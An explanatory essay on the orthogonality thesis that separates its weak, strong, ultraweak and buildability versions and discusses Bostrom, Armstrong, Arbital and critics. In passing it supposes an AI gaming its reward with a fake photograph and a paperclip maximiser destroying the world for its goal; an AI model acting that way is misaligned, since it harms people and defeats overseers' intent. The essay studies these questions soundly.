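# What the orthogonality thesis claims about goal-directed AI

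## Intelligence, goals and agents: the terms of the claim

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any ultimate goal. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", like the axes of a graph. If one axis showed intelligence and the other showed goals, nearly every point on the graph would stand for an agent that could exist.

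The orthogonality thesis could be true even if nobody ever built a goal-directed machine, or if the world were full of benevolent ones. People often mistake it for a forecast that the AI systems that matter most will be agents with goals, or that those goals will probably be harmful, but someone can accept the thesis and reject both forecasts.

### Intelligence without wisdom

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent is intelligent in this sense if it forecasts well and finds effective ways to achieve its goals, whether or not those goals are sensible or decent.

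In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong wrote that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", which he kept only because it was established. The choice of word affects how plausible the thesis looks. Armstrong observes that it sounds reasonable to say that all rational beings would arrive at the same morality, but ridiculous to say that all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task. A critic can reply that the second claim is not a fair translation of the first, because "rational" means more than "efficient". Bostrom agrees that it does for some philosophers, and he avoids the word "rational" for that reason.

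Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about future pain in the ordinary way unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday. Parfit held that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very clever. He could, for example, find the one dentist who works without anaesthetic on Tuesdays and talk his way into an appointment. Bostrom wants a concept of intelligence that helps predict what a system would do, and a system can be powerful without being fully rational.

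For AI systems, "level of intelligence" here means capability, or how much a system can achieve across varied tasks. Armstrong defines a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average person, though he allows restricting this to tasks a person could do over the internet. A superhuman AI does better than the best human at all or nearly all tasks.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and the paperclip maximiser

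An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because doing so serves a final goal. In Armstrong's example, someone holds a gun to your head. Your final goal is not to get shot, so your instrumental goals become whatever the gunman wants, down to the smallest detail. If the gun is taken away, those instrumental goals vanish, though your intelligence hasn't changed. Filing a tax return is also an instrumental goal for nearly everyone who does it.

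The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Instrumental convergence is the separate thesis that agents with very different final goals may share some instrumental ones, such as staying in operation.

The stock example of an odd final goal is the paperclip maximiser, a highly intelligent agent that cares only about making paperclips. Bostrom's earlier paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives it as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal. By 2012 Bostrom had added an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and one that calculates the decimals of pi for ever. A paperclip maximiser could understand metallurgy, markets and human psychology better than any person, and use all of that knowledge to get more paperclips.

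In the earlier paper, Bostrom pairs the paperclip maker with a much less quoted example, a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt or free itself. He finds both perfectly conceivable. Together they illustrate the thesis better than the paperclip maker alone, because the thesis allows for a superintelligence that serves humanity as readily as one that threatens it.

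### Utility functions

The cleanest way to see how goals and intelligence could come apart is a design in which they are separate components. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a score. An agent with such a rule at its core predicts how likely each outcome is after each action open to it, and then takes the action with the highest expected score:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

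Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's score. "Intelligence" refers to prediction and search, while $U$ alone specifies the goal.

Suppose a machine has ten metres of wire and must use one of two presses. Half the time, press A turns the wire into 100 paperclips; otherwise it jams and leaves the wire whole. Press B always turns the wire into 60 paperclips. If $U$ counts paperclips, A is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and B is worth 60, so the machine uses B. If $U$ counts metres of wire left over, A is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and B is worth 0, so the machine uses A. The machine makes the same predictions and chooses by the same method in both cases.

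As Armstrong says, the thesis is trivially true for an AI with this design, because a programmer could replace its utility function with another. His condition is that the function must be a real part of the program, which the agent consults when it acts. An observer can also write down a utility function to summarize how a system tends to behave, but a programmer can't change the system's goal by replacing that summary. Neural networks, evolved algorithms and human beings don't have a separate component that holds the goal, so the thesis needs an argument in their case.

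### What counts as an agent

In the thesis, an agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it predicts from them. Since predictions are hard to observe from outside, Armstrong offers an informal test for whether a system has a goal, which is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is presumably one of its goals. He concedes that the question is "very tricky" and that his test is not a rigorous definition.

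Taken alone, the test also counts things that have no goals. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but nobody would say it has a goal. This is a reason to keep prediction in the definition and to treat the test as evidence of a goal.

A thermostat does slightly better than the marble. Whether the room starts at 12 degrees or 28, it ends near 20, so the thermostat passes over that range. But it follows one fixed rule and doesn't forecast what the heating will do. If someone opens a window in January, the thermostat keeps the boiler running because it has no other way to respond. It has a goal in at most a very weak sense, and almost no intelligence.

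The case for calling a chess program an agent is much stronger. It steers towards checkmate from thousands of different positions, against opponents with quite different styles, by working out where each move would lead. But it is an agent only within the game. If someone reaches for the plug, the program does not respond, because its model of the game does not include plugs. Bostrom similarly denied that the chess computer Deep Blue was a superintelligence, because it was smart in only one narrow domain. Chess programs also provide the most familiar intuition for the thesis. Armstrong relays an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

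The test can show very little about a chatbot that answers one question, because there is only one starting position and one outcome. If the chatbot answers a hundred questions, the outcomes, such as a recipe, a sonnet and some tax advice, differ as much as the questions do. An observer could describe all of these as a single outcome, "a helpful answer", and then the chatbot passes, but mainly because the description is so broad. For a firmer verdict, an experimenter could give the same chatbot tools and a task of many steps, block the first route it takes, and see whether it finds another way to the same result. So a system may count as an agent in one arrangement and show little sign of agency in another.

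### Four senses of "possible"

The thesis is about which agents are possible, and that word can mean at least four things.

An agent is logically consistent if its description contains no contradiction. Bostrom's graph shows agents that are possible in this sense. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser seems to be one, but an agent whose only goal is to be stupid cannot achieve that goal and remain highly intelligent.

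An agent is physically realisable if something in our universe could run it. This rules out AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, because no computer can calculate its choices. It also counts against extremely complicated goals, such as Armstrong's example of one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe.

An agent is buildable if people could produce it by some method within their reach. An agent that is physically possible might still not be buildable. For example, every process by which humans could create a superintelligence might also push its goals in the same direction.

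Finally, an agent may be likely to be built, depending on who makes AI, how they make it, and what for. Armstrong expects real teams to aim for a narrow range of possible goals, but says they may miss that range, or hit it and then find that it was not what they wanted.

Anything people are likely to build is something they can build, anything they can build is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically consistent. None of these implications holds in reverse. Bostrom guards against one such reversal in a footnote, where he says that the logical possibility of combining a goal with a level of intelligence does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence some chosen goal, even for people who know how to create one. An argument that starts from the consistency of a paperclip maximiser and ends with a warning about next year's products therefore needs separate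 support for the later steps.

### The expectations the thesis was meant to oppose

Bostrom and Armstrong were arguing against the expectation that any sufficiently intelligent machine will be moral, or at least that all such machines will end up pursuing the same thing, whatever their makers intended. Armstrong uses the name "Convergence" for the claim that all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals. He grants that people who deny that objective moral facts exist may think the orthogonality thesis is too obvious to need defending. He defended it because he found the opposite view "surprisingly common", and he names two people who held versions of that view.

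András Kornai of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences relies on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argues that an agent acting voluntarily for some purpose must regard that purpose as good, by its own idea of good. It cannot act without some freedom and well-being, so it must regard these as necessary goods and therefore claim a right to them. Any other agent with purposes has the same ground for the same claim, so consistency requires the first agent to respect the freedom and well-being of all the others. If the argument works, wickedness is a kind of logical error, and better reasoners should commit it less.

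Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, is more cautious than that summary suggests. He proposes a research programme to turn Gewirth's reasoning into a formally verified proof, and claims only that a flawless version would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for machines able to follow it. He also lists problems that a proof would not solve. The machines might not recognise humans as agents with purposes, or they might tolerate the contradiction, as people do.

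Armstrong's other example is Mark Waser. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Waser (2009) restates his view from the year before that ethical behaviour is an "attractor" for goal-driven systems, meaning a state they tend towards from many different starting points. He thinks humans are basically moral and behave badly through lack of foresight and intelligence. He also proposes defining intelligence as the ability and desire to live and work together in an inclusive community and improve life for all. The attractor claim is a prediction, and it would refute Convergence's critics if it came true. The definition only changes which systems count as intelligent. It excludes a paperclip maximiser, but the maximiser still plans exactly as well as before, so anyone worried about it can raise the same concern using a different word for that ability.

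Bostrom attributes part of the appeal of such views to a habit of reading human motives into machines, as when people say that a car "didn't want to start". He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazine covers, on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and didn't consider what a giant insect would find attractive. An AI could be stranger than the alien, because an evolved creature would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Fears about AI can rest on the same habit as hopes, since resentment of one's masters is also a human motive.

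Bostrom goes further and says that simple goals such as paperclip-making would be easier to give an AI than human-like values. The thesis does not cover how easy different goals are to build into an AI. Armstrong leans the other way from Bostrom, arguing that human goals are the easiest for people to understand and therefore the easiest to try to implement.

### Hume's passions and Yudkowsky's minds

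The separation of intelligence from goals has a well-known precedent in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume argues that a passion can be unreasonable in only two senses. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or it may lead a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn the passion. Hume therefore says it would not be unreasonable to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". This preference resembles that of the hypothetical AI that would destroy the world to make paperclips.

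Hume also held that reason alone cannot move the will, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes that scholars disagree sharply over what he meant and how he argued for it. The orthogonality thesis does not depend on settling this dispute. Bostrom points out that it could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, for instance because an agent had other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. Armstrong describes the thesis as analogous to Hume's but narrower, with "intelligence" and "final goals" in place of the weightier "reason" and "morality".

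In a more recent essay, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws all human minds as a tiny dot inside a vast space of possible minds, most of them unlike anything people have met. Bostrom makes the same point with Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose minds are close together in this space. Yudkowsky adds that, among minds that a trillion bits could specify, the statement "all minds do X" has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and "at least one mind does X" has as many chances to be true.

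The large number of possible minds is a good reason to be wary of claims about all of them, but it doesn't prove those claims false. Some are true however many minds there are. For example, no mind can square the circle with ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. A mind could still have that goal, but it would never succeed. Kornai uses this example and hopes to put moral behaviour on the same footing as geometry. The number of possible minds would be no objection to a proof of that kind.

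## Stating the thesis and telling its versions apart

A valid proof that every highly intelligent mind behaves morally would refute the orthogonality thesis. Most objections are more modest, and whether they succeed depends on the exact wording of the thesis. Bostrom wrote, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He then said more plainly that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

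Other writers have since narrowed, strengthened or replaced those sentences, usually keeping the name "orthogonality thesis". One resulting claim is so modest that hardly anyone disputes it. Another is a statistical claim that neither Bostrom nor Armstrong set out to defend.

### Bostrom's wording, phrase by phrase

Bostrom uses "possible agents" to mean every agent that could exist, and the AIs people have built are a tiny fraction of these. Even a long list of AIs that lack a particular combination of goal and intelligence is therefore very weak evidence that the combination is impossible. One clear example is enough to prove that it is possible.

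"Freely vary" has caused more trouble, partly because of the word "orthogonal" beside it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls the name a poor choice. It reports that in the most popular comments on two question-and-answer threads about statistics, "orthogonal" means "not correlated". Bostrom's picture of a graph doesn't support that reading, because a graph's axes can be at right angles even when the quantities are correlated. On a chart of human height against weight, for example, the dots for real people cluster around a rising line because taller people tend to be heavier. The right angle only guarantees that the chart has a place for every pair of values, so Bostrom's graph leaves open where the dots for real AIs would fall.

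In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) notice another gap in the same phrase. Bostrom doesn't mention the agent's surroundings, so he could mean that almost every pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in any environment, or only that each pairing is possible in some environment. Their counterexamples involve an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with ability across most kinds of task, that rewrites its own goals so that powerful agents around it will trust its promises. As they acknowledge, these cases count against only the first claim. They accept the thesis in full where an AGI is far stronger than everything around it.

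The hedge "more or less any" occurs twice. Miller and colleagues take it as a sign that Bostrom was describing what we should typically expect to be possible, not proposing an exceptionless law. But the hedge doesn't specify the exceptions, and this matters for the most intelligent systems. In a comment on a reference page about the thesis, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano remarks that someone could read the hedge as excluding the very highest levels of intelligence from the thesis. He thinks, judging by Bostrom's other writing, that Bostrom meant to exclude only low levels.

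The phrase "in principle" means the claim leaves aside practical difficulty, consistent with Bostrom's footnote on how hard it may be to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) similarly restates the thesis as the claim that a mind can exist with any combination of intelligence level and preferences. It warns that the possibility of building something is no reason to expect that we will build it.

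### The exceptions Bostrom allows

Bostrom names three places where the graph might have gaps. First, a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motives, because complex motives take a lot of memory. Second, an agent may not "have" a motive unless the motive is part of how it makes decisions, which also takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. For example, storing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on a thermostat's memory chip does not give the thermostat a motive to protect human rights. Third, an agent that wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself.

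In 2012 Bostrom called these "weak constraints". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares that text with the matching passage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and finds that the book omits the word "weak". The book also shortens the thesis itself, leaving out "axes" and "possible agents", so someone who reads only the later version can tell that the claim is about possibility only from the words "in principle".

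*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* also objects that the exceptions are large enough to defeat the claim, since huge regions of possible goals are incompatible with huge regions of possible intelligence. This objection has some merit. A system with 1,000 bits of memory for its goal can distinguish at most $2^{1000}$ goals, and the number of possible goals is unlimited, so any fixed amount of memory rules out nearly all of them. But any goal with a finite description fits in every system with enough memory, so the exceptions are combinations of simple minds and complicated goals. People who argue about the thesis are mostly interested in very intelligent minds with simple, strange goals, which these exceptions don't cover.

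The same reply works against a bolder version of the objection. A participant in the discussion of *Beliefs Are Chosen To Serve Goals* claims to have killed the thesis "stone-dead", because some goals cannot be represented in an overly simple model of the world. Bostrom conceded nearly the same point when he first stated the thesis.

### Armstrong's narrower versions

Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis has exceptions and is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples uses a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains a true sentence that nobody can prove within the system. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel sentence of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. If we treat each version of the agent as a formal system, the agent can't achieve its goal by becoming that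 being, because that being can't prove its own Gödel sentence. If the agent then considers an even more intelligent version of itself, it faces a new Gödel sentence.

The Gödel goal seems to fail because what it requires changes with the agent's intelligence, so nobody can hold the goal fixed while varying the intelligence. Being impossible to achieve can't be the whole problem, since Armstrong allows impossible goals, such as finding a disproof of modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". An intelligent agent would soon see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, and it could start working on that.

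Other goals refer to intelligence more directly. An agent might want to be much less efficient, or want to impress people who would prefer it that way. Armstrong grants that such an agent could start at any level of intelligence, but it wouldn't stay there long, and he finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. He also excludes goals too unwieldy to use, such as the one that fills five planets, or one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time.

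After excluding those cases, he defends this claim: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. He mentions only high intelligence because, he says, an agent can always be made stupider. That isn't quite right, since an agent that loses enough memory may also lose its complicated goal, which is Bostrom's first exception. The error matters little, because worries about the orthogonality thesis concern highly intelligent agents.

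Armstrong also declines to argue that goals and intelligence can vary freely "in any dynamical sense". He argues only that certain states are possible. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser can have a place on Bostrom's graph even if no less intelligent one could grow into it and still want paperclips. So if someone finds an AI whose goals shift as it becomes more capable, that is evidence about how one agent develops, and it counts against Armstrong's claim only if it shows that no agent that intelligent could have the original goals. Miller and colleagues describe a case like this, in which an AGI begins as a paperclip maximiser and trades away parts of its goal. They classify it as a counterexample to orthogonality, but they do not dispute that an AGI could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips.

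For AIs that people could build, Armstrong thinks his arguments make the restricted thesis more likely but don't prove it. For these AIs he aims to show something weaker, that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that this can be read in two ways. Armstrong probably meant that very few pairings of high intelligence with a goal are impossible. But according to the essay, his wording more naturally suggests that a highly intelligent AI is almost equally likely to have any goal, which would be a much stronger claim than the one he was trying to weaken. The word "could" favours the first reading, as does Armstrong's main argument, which describes ways to construct agents and doesn't estimate how often any goal would occur.

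In an earlier version of his abstract, Armstrong concluded that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it "with any goal". In the published version, he softened this to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals". The published wording is the better one to quote because it allows for some goals that people can't install by any method.

### Weak, strong and ultraweak forms

Bostrom and Armstrong ask whether an agent can exist at each point on the graph, but not how much extra difficulty being that agent would involve. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page from Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and AI alignment, treats these as separate questions. The AI Alignment Forum hosts a copy of the page, last updated in February 2025, which names Yudkowsky first among its editors.

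The page begins with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many. We could estimate how many paperclips a plan would produce, search for better plans, and keep ourselves fed in the meantime. We would want the paperclips for the money, but we would reason about steel and factories in the same way as a being that wanted paperclips for their own sake.

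We couldn't achieve some goals even for that payment. A hash function scrambles any input into a fixed-length number in a way nobody knows how to control. If the aliens paid us to make the hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible, we wouldn't know how. We also couldn't put a number of apples on a table that was both even and odd. Arbital therefore restricts the thesis to tractable goals, meaning goals for which someone could find effective actions if they had a reason to look. Armstrong's version includes his example of an agent trying to disprove modus ponens, but Arbital's excludes it.

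In the weak form, for every tractable goal there is a possible agent that pursues it. This agent must be highly intelligent, since the page opens by defining the thesis in terms of "arbitrarily intelligent agents". The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, complicated, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself or, in the page's words, that "the agent is as tractable as the goal".

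It is easiest to see the difference with some notation. Let $G(a)$ be the final goal of agent $a$ and $L(a)$ its level of intelligence. Without the hedges, the existence claim is

$$\forall g\ \forall l\ \exists a:\quad G(a)=g \ \text{ and }\ L(a)=l$$

or in words, for every goal $g$ and every level $l$ there is an agent with both. The weak form limits $g$ to tractable goals and $l$ to high levels. For the strong form, choose some standard of success at achieving $g$. Let $S(g)$ be the smallest cost at which any mind, whatever its motive, could find actions that meet the standard, and let $C(g)$ be the smallest cost at which an agent with $g$ as its final goal could do so. The strong form is then

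$$C(g) = S(g)\quad \text{for every tractable } g$$

Suppose a mind working for the aliens' money needs 100 units of computation a day to run a planet's paperclip industry. If the strong form is true, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can also do the job with 100. But perhaps that agent would need 30 more units to stop itself from noticing that paperclips are pointless. The weak form would still be true, because the agent exists, but the strong form would be false, because the agent needs 130 units to do what the paid mind does with 100. Arbital describes this sort of defect as one way the strong form could fail.

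The page also avoids making the strong form true by definition, because it counts only the search for actions in the outside world towards $S(g)$. An agent that can rewrite itself must also work out how to keep $g$ as its goal and what kind of successor would share that goal. If those problems proved especially hard for every goal except kindness to sapient life, a defender could not include that difficulty in $S(g)$, and it would count against the thesis.

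People who accept the same sentence about "no extra difficulty" can still disagree about how large a handicap would falsify it. In the comments under the Arbital page, Yudkowsky suggests that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal to it in technology. In the example above, 105 would pass that test and 130 would fail. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which the efficiency approaches 100 per cent as systems become more sophisticated. Even if 50 per cent efficiency were enough, he considered 99 per cent confidence in the thesis far too high, although he would then call the claim "very likely". He also asked whether "arbitrarily intelligent" was meant to cover a crude search with unlimited computing power. If so, efficiency no longer matters and the claim becomes much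 easier to defend.

Another commenter on the page complains that the phrase "any goal" is ambiguous. Defenders of the thesis had told the commenter that circular preferences, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, don't count as goals. If "any goal" means any goal that a powerful mind can have, the thesis is a tautology. If it means any goal we haven't yet ruled out, the commenter expects further discoveries to rule out more. Yudkowsky replies that the arguments which rely on the thesis need it to hold only for non-circular goals, since a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would both still be possible. That is a fair answer for those arguments, but the commenter is right that anyone who asserts the thesis should state the permitted goals in advance, as Armstrong does, instead of excluding goals one at a time when they cause problems.

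Arbital also mentions an "ultraweak" version, without defining it, when considering whether the argument from the vast number of possible minds proves too much. If that number shows that some minds want paperclips, it seems to show equally that some believe 2 + 2 = 5. We might grant that minds with this belief exist and still expect them to be feeble, hampered by other defects or very complicated to specify. A sceptic could say the same about minds that want paperclips. The ultraweak version is presumably only what this sceptic grants, that for every goal there is a possible mind that has it, with no claim about how intelligent that mind could be.

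### From possible minds to human methods

According to Arbital, the thesis matters because it is a key premise for two claims, that people can build a nice AI and that they can fail in the attempt without the AI deciding to be nice anyway. Both claims are about what people can do. The weak form can't establish either on its own, since a possible agent need not be buildable. The strong form can't either, since a design could be simple and efficient without any human method ever finding it.

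An unfinished part of the Arbital page lists three "refinements" about the methods humans could use to build AI. "Implementation dependence" means that these methods are varied enough to produce both AIs that share our values and AIs that don't. "Value loadability" means that at least one of the methods lets its users put in whatever goal they like. "Pragmatic inevitability", a rival to the thesis, means that almost all of the methods produce agents that behave as if they were pursuing the same goal.

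Value loadability resembles the buildability claim, the idea that if people can build highly intelligent AI at all, they can build it with a very wide range of final goals. The order of the quantifiers distinguishes them. Let $M$ be the set of methods within human reach:

$$\text{Buildability:}\quad \forall g\ \exists m \in M:\ m \text{ can produce a highly intelligent agent with goal } g$$

$$\text{Value loadability:}\quad \exists m \in M\ \forall g:\ m \text{ can produce a highly intelligent agent with goal } g$$

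Here $g$ runs over the wide range of goals. A workshop that needs a separate mould for each shape satisfies the first formula, and a workshop with one 3D printer that makes every shape satisfies the second. Value loadability therefore entails buildability, but not the reverse. An engineer would much rather have value loadability, because with only buildability each new goal might require inventing a new method.

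Arbital notes that even with value loadability, a designer who wanted a good AI would also need to be able to describe the values to load. The page's case that aligning AI with human values is both necessary and possible rests mainly on implementation dependence. The page also treats implementation dependence as the negation of pragmatic inevitability, which isn't quite right. Both would be true if 999 methods in 1,000 led to the same harmful goal and the last one led to a kind AI, because pragmatic inevitability concerns almost all methods and implementation dependence needs only one good method and one bad one.

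The plainest denial of buildability is what Armstrong calls "Incompleteness", the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by us could have. This is a weaker claim than Convergence, but he observes that it is enough to contradict orthogonality. People usually argue about Convergence instead. He admits that his own arguments work less well against Incompleteness, because it is more plausible that some goals are unreachable than that nearly all are.

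### AIs that people actually build

The last version concerns neither possible agents nor available methods. The statistical independence claim is that, among AIs that people actually build, an AI's capability level gives no information about its final goal:

$$P(g \mid l) = P(g)$$

The thesis is an existence claim, which can hold even if capability and final goals are correlated, although many readers take "orthogonal" to mean that the two are statistically independent. Suppose developers have built 200 AIs, 100 of modest capability and 100 highly capable. Of the modest ones, 50 have the final goal of helping people and 50 want paperclips. Of the highly capable ones, 95 want to help and 5 want paperclips. An AI drawn at random has a 72.5 per cent chance of wanting to help. If we learn that it is highly capable, the chance rises to 95 per cent, so capability and goals are not independent.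 The existence claim still holds for both goals, because the highly capable AIs include five that want paperclips.

If all 200 want to help people, the chance that any one of them does is 100 per cent whether or not we know its capability level, so independence holds. This is also the world that a believer in moral convergence would hope to see. Statistical independence therefore can't serve as a stronger form of the orthogonality thesis. It neither implies nor follows from any of the other versions.

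| Version | The claim | What it entails | What would refute it | Words that signal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraweak form | For every goal $g$, some possible mind has $g$ | None of the others | A goal that no mind could have | "some mind somewhere", "the space of minds is vast" |
| Weak form | For every tractable $g$ and every high level $l$, some possible agent has both | The ultraweak form, for tractable goals | A broad class of tractable goals that no highly intelligent agent could have | "can exist", "could in principle", "compatible with" |
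| Strong form | For every tractable $g$, $C(g) = S(g)$ | The weak form | A tractable goal that costs more to pursue for its own sake than for pay | "no extra difficulty", "as tractable as the goal" |
| Buildability claim | If human methods can produce highly intelligent AI, then for each $g$ in a very wide range some method can produce it with $g$ | The weak form for that range of goals, if people can build such AI at all | Large categories of goals that no human method can produce | "we could build", "humanly feasible" |
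| Statistical independence claim (not the thesis) | $P(g \mid l) = P(g)$ among AIs built | None of the others | A correlation, in either direction, between capability and goals | "uncorrelated", "no relationship", "just as likely" |

The labels "weak" and "strong" mean different things in different texts. When Armstrong mentions "the strong Orthogonality thesis", he means a claim about which agents can exist, which he contrasts with his "extremely little constraint" version. In Arbital, strength concerns the difficulty of building an agent with a given goal, and for Miller and colleagues it concerns how many environments the claim covers. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes "entirely" that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds. It argues instead against what it calls "empirical orthogonality", the expectation that arbitrary,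 silly goals would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. Because an argument against one version of "strong orthogonality" may leave the other three untouched, it is better to write out the claim itself, such as "for every goal there is an agent".

The word "independent" can also cause confusion. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) describes intelligence and final goals as "logically independent" and adds that a system can have any goal "without contradiction". The word "logically" makes this a claim about what is possible. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes a looser summary by Bostrom, which calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables". Bostrom included the qualifier "with some caveats", but readers trained in statistics will naturally take the phrase as a claim about correlation, so he is partly to blame for the confusion.

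*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) correctly states the thesis as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is "compatible" with any type of goal. A few lines later it concludes that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically" as a system gets smarter, but the existence claim implies only that they need not emerge. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more careful. It glosses the thesis as the absence of any "intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, a phrase that could mislead on its own, but then explains that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. This version is consistent with believing that capable AIs usually turn out kind.

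*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the wrong version of the orthogonality thesis. It calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, an assumption it equates with the thesis. Its evidence is that evolved intelligence is full of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is plausible, and it would be a good reason to doubt that goals and intelligence develop separately in animals, but it doesn't show that any combination of the two is impossible. What a paperclip maximiser learned would also depend on its goal.

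### Three smaller misreadings

The orthogonality thesis requires only that, for each goal, some possible agent has it. People sometimes take it to mean that any AI design will accept any goal, but Arbital gives a counterexample. AIXI-tl is a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, so that a computer could in principle run it. Its goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and nobody could easily adapt it to pursue filling the world with huge diamonds. If its makers rewarded it when a camera detected a diamond, it would pursue the reward, and a convincing photograph in front of the lens would do just as well. This is consistent with the thesis, because the agent with the diamond goal doesn't have to be AIXI-tl. Similarly, if engineers can't get a certain kind of neural network to adopt some goal, they have learned something about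 that kind of network, but they haven't shown that no possible agent could have the goal.

The thesis also doesn't imply moral relativism, which Arbital describes as the view that all moralities are on an equally uncertain footing. A paperclip maximiser calculates how many paperclips each plan will produce, which is a factual matter, and never considers which plan is right. If we watched it rewrite its own code, we would learn which programs produce more paperclips, but not that making paperclips is as well justified as saving lives, because the machine wasn't computing anything about justification.

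*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the point with a story about birdlike aliens who feel deeply that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One of them explains that "thirteen is correct" is a true answer to a question her species was born to ask. A creature that pursues something else isn't disagreeing with her about thirteen. People can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis whether or not they believe in objective moral truths. The thesis does conflict with the view that moral knowledge must motivate every mind that has it, but rejecting that view doesn't make someone a relativist.

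The remaining mistake is to apply the thesis to instrumental goals. It would be false of them because, whether or not they converge, they depend on an agent's intelligence. Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise what would help it, and to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns. A paperclip maximiser of low intelligence might just bend wire, while a highly intelligent one might study geology, buy a steelworks and be friendly to its bankers. Both have the same final goal, and nearly all the difference in what they do comes from their intelligence.

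Bostrom denies that the thesis makes an AI's behaviour unpredictable. If capable designers set out to give a machine a goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If the machine is a close copy of a human brain, it may inherit human motives, though he warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even if we know almost nothing about a machine's final goal, we may be able to work out some instrumental goals that would serve it. Each of these predictions relies on knowing something about the agent besides that it is intelligent.

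## Checking the step from possible agents to agentic AI in practice

We can't infer from a machine's intelligence what its goal is, or even whether it has one. People who cite the orthogonality thesis often move from claiming that people could build agentic AIs with a wide range of goals to forecasting that most of the important AIs people actually build will be agentic.

Let $B$ be the set of important AIs that people actually build, where "important" means having a large effect on the world. Then the two claims are:

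$$\text{Possible agency:}\quad \forall g\ \exists a:\ a \text{ is a highly intelligent agent with goal } g$$

$$\text{Prevalent agency:}\quad \frac{|\{x \in B : x \text{ is an agent}\}|}{|B|} > \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $g$ runs over a wide range of goals and $a$ over every AI that people could build, including those they never will build. But $x$ runs only over members of $B$.

### The tool world and the three-goal world

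The orthogonality thesis doesn't entail the forecast that AI will be agentic in practice. Engineers could learn how to build a superintelligent agent with almost any goal and find that nobody wants one. Customers might instead buy translators, theorem provers and programs that design enzymes, each of which returns an answer and stops. The thesis would then be true, even as a claim about what people can build, but the forecast would be false.

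AI agents could run the shipping lines, the laboratories and most of the banks even if every method of building a highly intelligent agent gave it one of the same three goals, whatever its makers intended. The forecast would then be true, but people couldn't build agents with a wide range of goals. The forecast therefore doesn't entail the buildability claim.

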